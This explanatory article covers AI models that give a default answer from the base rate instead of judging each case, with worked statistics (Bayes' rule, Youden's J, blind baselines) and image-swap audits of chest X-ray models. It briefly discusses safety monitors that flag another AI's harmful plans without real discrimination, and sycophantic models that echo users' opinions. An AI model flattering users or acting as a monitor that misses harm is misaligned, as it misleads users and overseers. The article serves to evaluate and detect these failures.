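# When AI models give the usual answer instead of judging the case

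## What it means to answer from the base rate

Some AI models judge cases one at a time, such as chest scans, changes to a program, or records of what another AI system did. Such a model can give the same answer to nearly every case, whatever the case shows. Usually this is the answer that was most common in its training, such as "normal", "no concerns" or "looks fine". Because most cases in this kind of work are ordinary, the model is right most of the time, and its results can look like those of a careful judge.

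If 20 of 1,000 scans are abnormal, a model that writes "normal" on every scan is right 98% of the time and finds none of the 20. More generally, if a share p of the cases is positive, a classifier that always gives the majority answer has an accuracy of 1 − p and detects no positive cases (Bulgakov and Turchin, 2026, *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*).

The problem is older than computers. In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of 2,803 experimental tornado forecasts, 96.6% of them correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how, within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time, without "any study of the meteorological record". But Finley had predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, and the constant forecast would have predicted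 none.

### The terms, on one table

Suppose the scans contain one useful sign, a shadow that appears in all 20 abnormal scans and in 49 of the 980 normal ones. A second model flags every scan with the shadow. The table compares it with the model that always writes "normal" and two others whose answers also don't depend on the scan.

| Model | Abnormal scans flagged (of 20) | Normal scans flagged (of 980) | Answers right | Precision | J |
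|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "normal" | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | no flags | 0 |
| Flags every shadow | 20 | 49 | 95.1% | 29% | 0.95 |
| Always "abnormal" | 20 | 980 | 2.0% | 2% | 0 |
| Flags 2% at random (on average) | 0.4 | 19.6 | 96.1% | 2% | 0 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that belong to a class, here 2% for abnormal scans. It is called the prevalence in medicine and the prior in probability theory. A model's *score* is its estimate of how likely a case is to be positive, which here means abnormal. Its *verdict* is the yes or no it reports, and the *threshold* is the score above which the model flags a case as positive. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and usually also reduces the number of abnormal scans the model catches.

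The *catch rate* is the share of truly positive cases that the model flags, and the *miss rate* is the share it doesn't flag. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, which is 49 of 980, or 5%, for the model that goes by the shadow. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, which is 20 of 69, or 29%, for the same model. *J* is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. It is one for a perfect judge and zero for any model whose answers don't depend on the input. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed this measure in November 1884 in response to Finley. Finley's catch rate was 55% and his false alarm rate was 2.6%. Murphy reports that his J was 0.523, compared with zero for the constant forecast that beat him on accuracy.

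### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a base rate with the evidence in a case, and it is easiest to use in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Before anyone looks at a scan, the odds that it is abnormal are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more often it appears in positive cases than in harmless ones. The shadow appears in 100% of abnormal scans and 5% of normal ones, so its likelihood ratio is 20. The rule is then a single multiplication:

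odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

For a scan with the shadow, this gives odds of 20 to 49 that it is abnormal, which is a probability of 20/69, or 29%. Counting from the table gives the same figure, since 69 scans have the shadow and 20 of those are abnormal.

The evidence has raised the probability from 2% to 29%, but "normal" is still the more probable answer. A perfect reasoner who must give the more probable answer will therefore write "normal" on all 1,000 scans, as would a model that read none of them. Only evidence with a likelihood ratio above 49 would change the answer.

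Real tests often provide strong evidence that still leaves the usual answer more likely. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, put the likelihood ratio of a positive mammogram at 13 to 33. For a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or particular risk factors, a positive result raises the probability of breast cancer from 0.2–0.3% to 3–9%, so "no cancer" is still by far the more likely answer. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) gives an example from language identification. A text fits a rare language a hundred times better than it fits English, but English is still the most probable language. The rare language accounts for less than a thousandth of the texts, so a model that always picks the most probable language could get every text in the rare language wrong with barely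 any change in overall accuracy.

The base rate can also matter more than the test result. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, describes a blood test that detects 72% of prostate cancers and gives a false positive for 7% of men without the disease. If an 80-year-old man with an assumed prior of 80% tests positive, the probability that he has cancer is 97%. For a 25-year-old with a prior of 0.5%, the same result means a probability of less than 5%. Giving both men the same answer would be a mistake, so it isn't wrong in itself for a model to rely on base rates.

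### Three conditions behind one verdict

A run of "normal" verdicts can come from three different conditions, and they call for different responses.

One possibility is that the model uses the base rate correctly. It gives each scan the probability of abnormality that Bayes' rule requires, which is 29% with the shadow and zero without it. Strong enough evidence can still outweigh the base rate. If a scan shows a sign that is 200 times as likely to appear in abnormal scans as in normal ones, the odds of abnormality become 200 to 49 and the model's answer changes to "abnormal". Such a model's judgment needs no repair. If its owners want to find the 20 abnormal scans, they should ask whether the chance of an abnormality exceeds, say, 10%, instead of which answer is more probable.

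In another case, the model gives higher scores to abnormal scans than to normal ones, but no score reaches the threshold, so the verdict is always the same. The evidence may be too weak, as the shadow is even for the perfect reasoner, or the model may adjust its score too little. For example, a model might give 8% to every scan with the shadow and almost nothing to the others. With the threshold at 50%, it would write "normal" every time. With the threshold at 5%, it would catch all 20 abnormal scans and raise 49 false alarms, the best result the shadow allows. A lower threshold recovers information that was in the score but not in the verdict. How much lower it should be depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

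The worst score is one unrelated to whether the scan is abnormal. The model might give every scan 2%, or give numbers that vary for other reasons. No threshold separates abnormal scans from normal ones, because both pass any threshold at the same rate, and J stays at zero. The area under the curve, a common summary of performance across all thresholds, is the probability that a random diseased person gets a higher result than a random healthy one. Habibzadeh gives its value for an uninformative test as 0.5, the same as for tossing a coin.

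An output is *prior-dominated* if the base rate or the frequencies in the training data determine it, whatever the case shows. A model is *input-insensitive* if its answers are unrelated to the part of the input that should decide them. When a model's score changes with the case but its verdict stays the same, the verdict is prior-dominated, but the model is still sensitive to its input. Someone who sees only the verdicts cannot tell this model from an input-insensitive one unless they include cases so clear that any judge who read them would depart from the usual answer.

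### Errors that are easy to confuse with it

Base-rate neglect is the opposite error. One formula covers both:

odds after = (odds before)^b × (likelihood ratio)^a

Bayes' rule sets both exponents to 1. If a is 0, the evidence has no effect and the estimate for the scan with the shadow stays at 2%. If b is 0, the base rate has no effect and the estimate for the same scan is 20 to 1, or 95%. Values of a between 0 and 1 describe a judge who adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call conservatism. If a is one half, the estimate is about 8%. *BASIL* (2025), a Bayesian assessment of sycophancy in language models, lists base-rate neglect and conservatism as separate departures from Bayes' rule in people.

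The classic evidence for base-rate neglect comes from *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1972), which argued that people predict whatever best matches their impression of a case, "with little or no regard for" its prior probability. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, also by Tversky and Kahneman, describes the experiment, in which participants read short personality sketches and judged whether each person was an engineer or a lawyer. Some were told that engineers made up 70% of the group, and others that they made up 30%. For every sketch, the odds that the person was an engineer should have been (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, times as high in the first condition as in the second, but the two sets of judgments were essentially the same. *Judgment under Uncertainty* also reports that participants used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch, but stopped using them when given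 even a sketch with no relevant information.

Clinicians make the same error. Morgan and colleagues asked 553 of them how likely a patient with a positive test is to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, if the test catches every case and gives false alarms in 5% of healthy people. The likelihood ratio is 20, as in the shadow example. The correct answer is 2%, but the median answer was 95%. Leaving out the base rate gives 95%, though some respondents may only have been repeating the test's specificity, which was stated in the question.

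Language models have also shown this error. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. In a diagnostic experiment in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), GPT-4o started with a belief of 0.96 that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After it saw 25 supporting and 25 contradicting facts, its estimate fell to 0.51, while the paper's Bayesian update gives 0.74. The 0.74 depends on how heavily the paper's method weights the earlier belief, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 would have left the estimate at 0.96. In any case, 0.51 discards the prior.

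Newer models do better when the task is explicit. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in conversation, but that modern reasoning models which can run code come close to the exact answer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that models use base rates quite accurately when the researchers ask them to reason. These results offer limited reassurance about judging scans, because a probability puzzle states the evidence, while a model that judges scans has to extract it from the image and may fail to do so. The right correction also depends on the direction of the error. A reminder that abnormal scans are rare should help a model that neglects base rates, but it would worsen the error in a model that already answers "normal" by default.

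Making mistakes on hard cases is different from answering from the base rate. Finley missed 23 of 51 tornadoes, which is a poor detection rate, but his tornado warnings had a likelihood ratio of about 21. A warning raised the odds of a tornado from 1:54 to 28:72, giving a precision of 28%. A judge who responds to the evidence fails mostly where the signs are faint. An input-insensitive model misses a collapsed lung as readily as a barely visible nodule, so performance on the easiest positive cases helps tell the two apart.

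A sycophantic model gives the answer that the user seems to want, so its answers vary with the user's opinion rather than with the scan. If the opinion changes and the scan stays the same, a sycophantic model changes its verdict, and a model that always gives the usual answer does not. If the user writes "just confirming that this one is clear", both models answer "normal", and their answers don't show which is which.

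### Two hard examples

Answering from the base rate can't be defined as always giving the same answer, or as always giving the most common one.

A model can answer at random in the right proportions. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026), a study of models that predict whether people want a room warmer or cooler, uses such a model as a baseline. If 70% of the sampled training answers are "no change", 20% "prefer cooler" and 10% "prefer warmer", it draws each answer with those probabilities, without using the features of the case. On the 1,000 scans, such a model would flag about 20, which is the right number, and would be right 96.1% of the time, but on average fewer than one of its flags would be on an abnormal scan. Its answers vary independently of the scans. In a small sample, its J can also be well above zero by chance.

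Something close to this happens in practice. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) swapped the X-rays and found that Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed.

The other hard example is a model whose default is "yes". LLaVA-Med-7B, which Lotfinia and colleagues also tested, answers Yes to every chest X-ray question. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests *monitors*, models that read another AI system's actions and flag harmful ones. The monitor sees only the harmless-looking early steps of a plan and has to predict whether the plan will turn unethical. In three of the five subject areas, one small model, Gemma3-4B, missed none of the unethical plans. But its precision, calculated for a base rate of 8%, was 8%, the same as if it had flagged every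 plan. Ranked by miss rate alone, it would come above every better monitor in the test. Its default is the rare answer, so the definition cannot depend on how common each answer is in real cases.

A default can also come from the prompt. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) describes "majority-label bias", in which a language model favours one answer because most of the examples in its prompt have the same answer, including on new cases that need a different one.

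These models are no more likely to flag a positive case than a harmless one, which is what J = 0 means. A model that ignores the case will always have J = 0, but so could a model that reads the scans and gets one kind of patient right and another kind backwards. A zero therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the case, but it is a reason to investigate what the model does with its input.

### If the usual answer is usually right

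When 98% of scans are normal, a model that writes "normal" every time is right 98% of the time. Few people can claim a better record, but the verdict gives the person who receives it no information about the particular scan. The model writes "normal" on 100% of the abnormal scans and 100% of the normal ones, so its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds that the scan is abnormal stay at 1 to 49, as they were before the verdict. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, a guide for doctors, describes a test result with this ratio as having "no diagnostic value".

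The same holds for flags. With a catch rate c and a false alarm rate f, Bulgakov and Turchin write precision as

p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f)

When c and f are equal, they cancel, leaving p, the base rate. This is why a flag from Gemma3-4B left the probability at 8%, and why a flag from the random model on the 1,000 scans would leave it at 2%.

The objection does have force in one situation, where a false alarm is as bad as a miss. The constant answer then makes 20 errors on the 1,000 scans and the model that goes by the shadow makes 49, so answering "normal" every time is the better policy. But that policy needs neither a model nor a scan. People pay for scans because they think a miss is worse, and they read "normal" as the result of an examination. Every abnormal scan in the example has the shadow, so a "normal" from the model that flags every shadow lowers the chance of an abnormality from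 2% to zero, while a "normal" from the constant model leaves it at 2%.

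## Comparing a model's score with an answer that ignores the input

The easiest check for a default answer requires no access to the model. Anyone who knows how many positive and harmless cases a test set contains can calculate what a constant answer would score and compare that with the score the developers report.

A systematic version of this check is the baseline that van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022) proposed in *The Dutch Draw*. They consider a model that picks a fixed share of the cases at random and flags those. A share of 0% is the constant answer "normal", and a share of 100% is the constant answer "abnormal". For each common measure they calculated the expected score at every share and took the best one as the baseline. With a base rate p and a flagged share q, for example, the expected accuracy is

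qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

This is a straight line in q, so it is highest at one end, and the best strategy that ignores the input is to give the more common answer every time. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) later proved that if the cases come in random order, no other strategy that ignores the input has a higher expected score.

### What a constant answer gets on each measure

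The table gives the best expected score that a model can get without reading the cases.

| Measure | Best blind score | At a base rate of 2% | At a base rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | the larger of p and 1 − p | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Catch rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | p | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 2p/(1 + p) | 0.039 | 0.667 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
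| Area under the ROC curve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| J | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate, 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate). If a model always answers "positive", its catch rate is 1 and its precision is p, the share of positive cases in the test set, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). When the two classes are equal in size, F1 is 0.667, which looks respectable. Some code classifiers get this score by always giving the same answer.

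F1 leaves out the harmless cases that the model correctly passes, so it also depends on which class the developers call positive. If they choose "normal", always answering "normal" gets an F1 of 0.99 on the 1,000 scans. *Macro-F1* removes the need for this choice by averaging the F1 of both classes. Always answering "normal" then gets 0.495, and flagging scans at random in the right proportion gets 0.5.

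*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the catch rate and the share of harmless cases that the model passes. A model that always gives the same answer scores 100% on one and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. The *ROC curve* plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it is the share of pairs of one positive and one harmless case in which the positive case scores higher, with ties counting as half. If a model gives every case the same score, every pair is a tie, so the area is 0.5.

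Van de Bijl and colleagues call it "a major warning sign" when a model scores below the baseline. They tried five standard methods on records of 303 patients, 139 of whom had heart disease. Answering "disease" for everyone gives an F1 of 0.629 on these records, and two of the five methods scored lower on the patients held back for testing.

But a model can use its input and still get a lower F1 than an answer that ignores it. Suppose half the cases are positive, and a model catches 50% of them with a false alarm rate of 10%. Its J is 0.4, but its F1 is 0.625, below the 0.667 for always saying "positive". Accuracy can also rank an answer that ignores the input above one that uses it, as it does with the model that flags every shadow.

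### Why J is zero for every blind answer

Suppose a model flags each case with probability q, whatever the case shows. If q is 0 or 1, the answer is constant, and any value in between gives random answers in that proportion. The model flags a share q of the positive cases, on average, and the same share of the harmless ones. Therefore

J = P(flag | positive) − P(flag | harmless) = q − q = 0

The proof assumes only that a flag is equally likely in both groups. It doesn't use the base rate, so the baseline for J is the same on every test set. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it gives the same information on a different scale.

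A model that tossed a coin for each of the 1,000 scans would still have a J above 0.2 in about one test out of 25, because its catch rate depends on only 20 abnormal scans.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) derive J another way in *Balanced Accuracy*. They consider models that judge other AI systems' responses so that developers can compare how often each system breaks a rule. If a system's true violation rate is x, and the judge has catch rate c and false alarm rate f, the measured rate is cx + f(1 − x). The measured difference between two systems is then the true difference multiplied by c − f, which is J. When J is zero, the measured rate is the same for a system that always breaks the rule as for one that never does.

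In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 responses are violations. One judge catches 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, and another catches 47 and raises 69. The second judge scores higher on accuracy (90% against 85%) and F1 (0.47 against 0.45), but the first scores higher on J (0.61 against 0.49). A judge that never reports a violation would be more accurate than either, at 91.7%.

Choosing by J also involves a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In this example, one more catch raises J by 1/83 and one more false alarm lowers it by 1/917, so J weights a miss about 11 times as heavily as a false alarm. The first judge catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only for someone who thinks a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

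J applies to yes-or-no verdicts. A more general measure, *mutual information*, also works for any number of possible answers and for graded scores. It is the average amount, in bits, by which the model's answer reduces uncertainty about the truth. It is zero exactly when the answer and the truth are statistically independent, which for yes-or-no verdicts is the same as J = 0. Before the model answers, the uncertainty about each of the 1,000 scans is 0.141 bits. The verdict of the model that goes by the shadow removes 0.082 bits on average, and a constant verdict removes none. Mutual information doesn't distinguish a model that is always right from one that is always wrong, whereas J is 1 for the first and −1 for the second.

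### Giving the model only the question

Many tests include a question with each case, and its wording can reveal the answer. A constant answer makes no use of such hints, so its score may be too easy to beat. Running a model on the questions alone provides a second baseline. Researchers have also used this control with chest X-ray questions.

*MIRAGE* (2026) turns the comparison into a ratio, the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. The ratio is hard to interpret without the score for guessing. On questions with four options, random guessing gets about 25%, so a model that gets 25% without images and 50% with them has a ratio of 50% even if the wording contained no clues to the answer. The score without images may also depend on how the image is withheld. *MIRAGE* tests GPT-5.1 once with the image removed without notice and once after telling the model that the image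 is missing and asking for its best guess.

The question-only baseline can be very high. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, ContraSense, from 4,698 items that defy common sense, such as a burning ice cube on a metal tray. A language model wrote the descriptions, an image generator drew them, and five people removed mismatched pictures and questions that gave away their own answers. The researchers also made a set of ordinary scenes in the same format. They replaced all the images with noise and asked eight models a multiple-choice question about each item, with five options, so guessing would score 20%. The models still averaged over 95% on the ordinary items but did far worse on the counter-intuitive ones.

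The two sets are hard to compare directly, because the ordinary items asked a common-sense question and the others asked what was odd about the picture. The 95% is a problem even without the comparison, because it leaves a model less than five points to gain by looking at the image. A developer who used these questions to choose between models could not tell which of them used the image. The models in the study include GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are old by late 2026, but newer models should be at least as good at guessing from the wording.

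ContraSense's scoring program records the answer as "A" if it finds no option letter in a reply. Leaving every reply empty would therefore earn a score equal to the share of items whose correct option is "A". A baseline has to go through the same scoring program as the model to catch effects like this.

### Stock sentences in radiology reports

A written report can't be marked simply right or wrong, so researchers have often scored generated reports by how closely their wording matches a radiologist's. BLEU and ROUGE, which *RadEval* (2025) lists among the most common measures, count the word sequences that two texts share. This favours stock sentences about healthy organs. Kale, Bhattacharyya and Jadhav (2023) point out in *Replace and Report* that even an abnormal report contains more normal sentences than abnormal ones, because it covers several organs.

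In *Clinically Correct Report Generation from Chest X-rays using Templates*, Pino, Parra and colleagues (2021) wrote one report describing a healthy person and submitted it for every image in IU X-ray, a public collection of chest X-rays. It scored 0.297 on BLEU, while two neural networks they had trained to write reports scored 0.202 and 0.231. When they used software to extract the diagnoses from each report and compared those instead, both networks scored higher than the constant report, with an average F1 of about 0.14 against 0.038.

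In one of their examples, the true report describes a mildly enlarged heart and a small pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on the right. A report that denies both findings in similar words scores 0.493 on BLEU, while one that states both correctly in different words scores 0.075.

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem persists. It compares 13 models that write reports on CT scans with a fixed normal report, built from the most typical normal text in each training set. On two collections of chest scans, the fixed report had a higher score than every model tested by ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE. It scored 0.448 on the CT-RATE collection, where the best model scored 0.421, and 0.518 on the other, where the best model scored 0.184. The fixed report came last on both collections when scored by F1 on extracted diagnoses.

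Measures that compare meaning instead of exact wording can also have high baselines. BERTScore compares texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words. According to the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the reply "Cannot be determined from this image" gets a BERTScore of about 0.81, comparable to the scores of fully correct reports.

Counting clinical errors is better, but it can favour a report that finds nothing. RadMatch uses a language model to match the findings in two reports, then counts the clinically significant ones that the generated report missed or made up. In 38 of 41 combinations of model and CT collection, the model made significantly more errors than the fixed normal report. On one collection of abdominal scans, the fixed report conveyed 1% of the significant findings and made 5.34 errors per scan. The best model there did use the scans,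 conveying 24.5% of the significant findings, but it made 5.38 errors per scan because its false claims offset the additional findings it caught. When Corbière and colleagues counted a false claim as a quarter of a miss, the number of combinations that beat the fixed report rose from 2 to 13.

Calculating J for one finding at a time gives a clearer answer. The model NV-Reason-CT reports atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in 47% of the CT-RATE scans where the radiologist reported it and in 11% of the others, so its J is 0.36. CT-CHAT reports it in 57% and 49% of the same two groups, so its J is only 0.08. Merlin defaults to an abnormal finding. It reports that the uterus has been removed in 86% of the abdominal scans for which the radiologist's report describes a prostate.

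### What a good overall score can hide

A model can beat every constant answer overall and still give its default answer for rare classes. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, found that CT-CHAT writes one identical normal report for 28.9% of the CT-RATE test scans. Its average F1 over 18 findings is 0.189, which beats the zero scored by a report that never mentions an abnormality. But it detects 21% of the most common quarter of findings and only 3.5% of the rarest quarter. Another model, SAMF, detects 19% of the most common quarter and none of the rarest.

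A system that Maye-Lasserre and colleagues built to detect findings first and write the report afterwards catches 63% of rare findings, about the same as its rate for common ones. This suggests that rare findings are not simply harder to see. Some of the gain may come from flagging findings more freely, since the system's overall precision is 0.41, compared with 0.49 for CT-CHAT.

J can hide the same failure when it combines several kinds of positive case. Suppose 18 of the 20 abnormal scans show fluid around the lungs and 2 show a collapsed lung. A model that catches all 18 but neither of the 2, with a 5% false alarm rate, has a J of 0.85. Separate catch rates for each finding show this reliably only if there are enough cases. If a model misses all n cases of a finding, its true catch rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Missing 2 out of 2 is therefore weak evidence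 that the model rarely catches collapsed lungs, while missing 30 out of 30 would put the catch rate below about 10%.

### How to read a published result

1. Find the number of positive and harmless cases in the test set, and check which class the authors call positive.
2. Calculate what "always positive" and "always negative" would score on the authors' own measure. For written answers, run one stock answer through their scoring program.
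3. Calculate J. If the paper gives the precision but not the false alarm rate f, rearranging the formula from Bulgakov and Turchin gives f = p × c × (1 − precision) / (precision × (1 − p)), where c is the catch rate. With a base rate of 2%, a catch rate of 30% and a precision of 28%, f is 1.6% and J is 0.28. The accuracy is 97%, so this model loses to constant "normal" on accuracy, but its flags do carry information about the scans.
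4. If the test asks questions about an image or document, look for the score of a model that saw only the questions. Without one, a high score isn't evidence that the model used the image or document.
5. Look up the catch rate for the rarest class that matters, and the number of cases behind it.

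## Swapping the image: tests on chest X-ray models

If a model that sees only the questions scores well, the test doesn't require the images. A model that does receive the images may still use them, and a swap test can settle whether it does. The tester keeps the question the same, replaces the image and checks whether the answer changes to match the new image.

In June 2026, Lotfinia and colleagues ran a large swap test on chest X-rays, using 2,548 yes-or-no questions and eight systems with publicly available weights. Five systems receive both the question and the X-ray: the general-purpose models Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B, and the medical models MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B. Two language models, MedGemma-27B-text and DeepSeek-R1-7B, receive only the question and serve as baselines. The last system receives only the X-ray and consists of simple classifiers, one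 per finding, that work from the output of RAD-DINO, an image model pretrained on chest X-rays.

The swap results come from the 1,852 questions that ask whether a finding such as pneumonia is present. The other 696 questions ask whether a sentence from a radiology report describes the X-ray correctly.

### How the two swaps work

Suppose an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, and the model correctly answers Yes when asked whether one is present. The researchers then ask the same question about X-rays from two other patients. One patient also has a collapsed lung, so the right answer is still Yes, while the other doesn't, so the right answer is No. If the original X-ray shows no collapsed lung, the researchers follow the same procedure with Yes and No exchanged.

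Lotfinia and colleagues calculate two rates from the questions that a system answered correctly on the original X-ray:

- the *unrelated-image answer rate*, K, is the share of these answers that stay the same when the new X-ray has the same label;
- the *opposite-label flip rate*, C, is the share that change when the new X-ray has the opposite label.

A perfect judge scores 100% on both K and C. A model that always gives the same answer scores 100% on K and 0% on C. A model that picks its answers by coin toss scores about 50% on both, so a C of 50% means little unless K is well above 50%.

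The two rates combine into J. Take n questions that the system answered correctly. Each question receives one new X-ray with the finding and one without it, so there are n of each kind. An answer kept under the same-label swap is correct for the new X-ray, and so is an answer changed under the opposite-label swap. The number of correct answers to the new X-rays is therefore n(K + C). Counting the same answers by what the X-rays show gives n × catch rate + n × (1 − false alarm rate). Setting the two counts equal gives

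K + C − 1 = catch rate − false alarm rate = J

Unlike the J from an ordinary test set, this J can't be raised by guessing from the question alone. A model that ignores the image might answer Yes when the question names a common finding and No when it names a rare one, which would give it a J above zero on an ordinary test set. In a swap test, every question comes with one X-ray of each kind, so anything that depends only on the question cancels out. Guessing from the question can also raise the area under the curve. For MedGemma-27B-text, which sees no X-rays, the area is 0.59 over all the questions but 0.50 when the researchers compare only cases with the same question.

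### What the eight systems did

| System | Receives | Correct answers kept, same label (K) | Correct answers changed, opposite label (C) | J on the new X-rays | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifiers | X-ray | 82.3% | 59.5% | 0.42 | 72.2% (finding questions only) |
| Gemma-4-26B | both | 77.7% | 53.6% | 0.31 | 68.8% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | both | 76.1% | 53.5% | 0.30 | 58.2% |
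| Qwen3-VL-32B | both | 74.3% | 48.4% | 0.23 | 65.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | both | 86.4% | 15.0% | 0.01 | 46.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | both | 100% | 0% | 0 | 47.9% |
| MedGemma-27B-text | question | 100% | 0% | 0 | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | question | 100% | 0% | 0 | 40.7% |

LLaVA-Med-7B always answers Yes, so it never changed a correct answer. Mistral-Small-4-119B answers Yes to only 8.4% of the finding questions. It changed 15.0% of its correct answers after swaps that changed the label and 13.6% after swaps that kept the label the same. Something in the image affects its answers, but apparently not the finding the question asks about.

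The 95% intervals for J lie above zero for the other four systems, so these systems do use the image. Even so, when the new X-ray had the opposite label, they kept between 40% and 52% of their originally correct answers, each of which was now an error. Some of these errors may come from misreading the new X-ray rather than ignoring it.

The results for single findings help separate the two explanations. On pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), the four systems changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers under the opposite-label swap. On atelectasis, three of the four changed only 2% to 6%. J can't exceed C because K can't exceed 100%, so those three systems have a J of at most 0.06 for atelectasis. A system can use the image for most findings and still give a default answer for another.

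A high J doesn't prove that the system responds to the finding itself. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the new X-rays only on the label, so the patients could differ in their other illnesses, in tubes and devices, or in how the hospital took the picture. Portable machines, for example, usually take the X-ray from front to back, and the patients are often sicker. On the 680 questions where both new X-rays had the same view as the original, J was 0.16 to 0.34 for the four systems, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 on all the finding questions. Part of their apparent skill may come from the view, though the smaller set may also contain a different mix of findings. No system moved to another group on these questions or on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a collection from a different hospital.

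The systems rank differently by accuracy. MedGemma-27B-text scores 55.3% without seeing an X-ray, higher than two models that receive one. On the 452 questions where every finding is present, it scores 91.8%, but always answering Yes would score 100%. On the 1,400 questions that include cases with and without the finding, it scores 46.4%, below the 53.6% that always answering No would score. The model answers Yes to 92.6% of the finding questions, so its score mainly reflects how many of the findings are present.

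A swap test uses only the model's answers, so outsiders can run one on a closed commercial model. They need a label for each image and two more queries per question. If the model's rates are like those of Gemma-4-26B, they can estimate J to within about 0.13, at 95% confidence, from 100 correctly answered questions. That is enough to detect a constant answer across all findings, but detecting one for a single finding takes a similar number of questions about that finding.

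### Covering part of the image

For the 452 questions where every finding is present, a radiologist had drawn a box around the evidence. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the box and, in a separate test, a rectangle of the same size in a far corner of the image. Blacking out the box changed 33.5% of the correct answers from MedGemma-1.5-4B, 29.8% from Gemma-4-26B and 17.5% from Qwen3-VL-32B. Blacking out the corner rectangle changed 3% to 10%. The marked region therefore affects these models' answers more than an arbitrary one does.

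But the RAD-DINO classifiers, which had the highest J in the swap test, changed only 6.3% of their correct answers when the box was blacked out. Evidence often remains outside the box, because an illness can affect both lungs, and because some findings have several boxes and the researchers covered only one at a time. Two radiologists also checked the boxes for accuracy. One rated only 58 of 120 as accurate, and the other only 47.

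Two radiologists also read X-rays with the boxes blacked out and were told to judge from the rest of the image where necessary. One changed 38% of their correct answers and the other changed 13%. If a model keeps its answer when the boxes are blacked out, that is therefore weak evidence that it ignored the image. Covering a region is more useful for finding which part of an image a model relies on, once a swap has shown that it relies on the image.

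### Why removing the image is a weaker test

Removing the image is easier than swapping it, because it doesn't require a second X-ray or any matching of labels. Lotfinia and colleagues tried sending no image, a square of random noise, and a photograph of a cat. The three models that read both the question and the X-ray and use the image said No to every finding question they answered when shown the noise or the cat. Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer. It replied "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest" to 1,562 of the cat pictures.

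Qwen3-VL-32B answered 72% of the 452 finding-present questions correctly with the real X-rays. When noise replaced the X-rays, it answered No to every question, so it got all the finding-present questions wrong and all the finding-absent questions right. The change in accuracy after removing the X-rays therefore depends on the model's default answer and the proportion of questions where the finding is present, as well as on how the model uses an X-ray.

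The default also depends on how the tester removes the image. Qwen3-VL-32B answered Yes to 30.5% of the finding questions when it received no image and to none when it received noise. The RAD-DINO classifiers answered Yes to 84% of the questions when shown the cat. *MIRAGE* found a default towards disease. The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro, a leading model of late 2025, to describe and diagnose medical images that they had not attached, repeating each request 200 times. "Normal" was among the most frequent diagnoses, but diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer, were together much more common.

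A blank or a cat is also unlike anything the model would receive in use. A model might answer Yes to every chest X-ray and No to every other picture. Replacing the X-ray with a blank or a cat would then reverse all its answers, which would look like complete reliance on the image. Swapping in another chest X-ray would show that J is zero.

Removing the X-ray did give a correct warning about the two weakest models in the audit. When noise or a picture of a cat replaced the X-ray, LLaVA-Med-7B kept all its correct answers and Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 87%. A model that gives nearly all the same answers without the X-ray is a good candidate for a swap test. A large change in answers after removal is harder to interpret.

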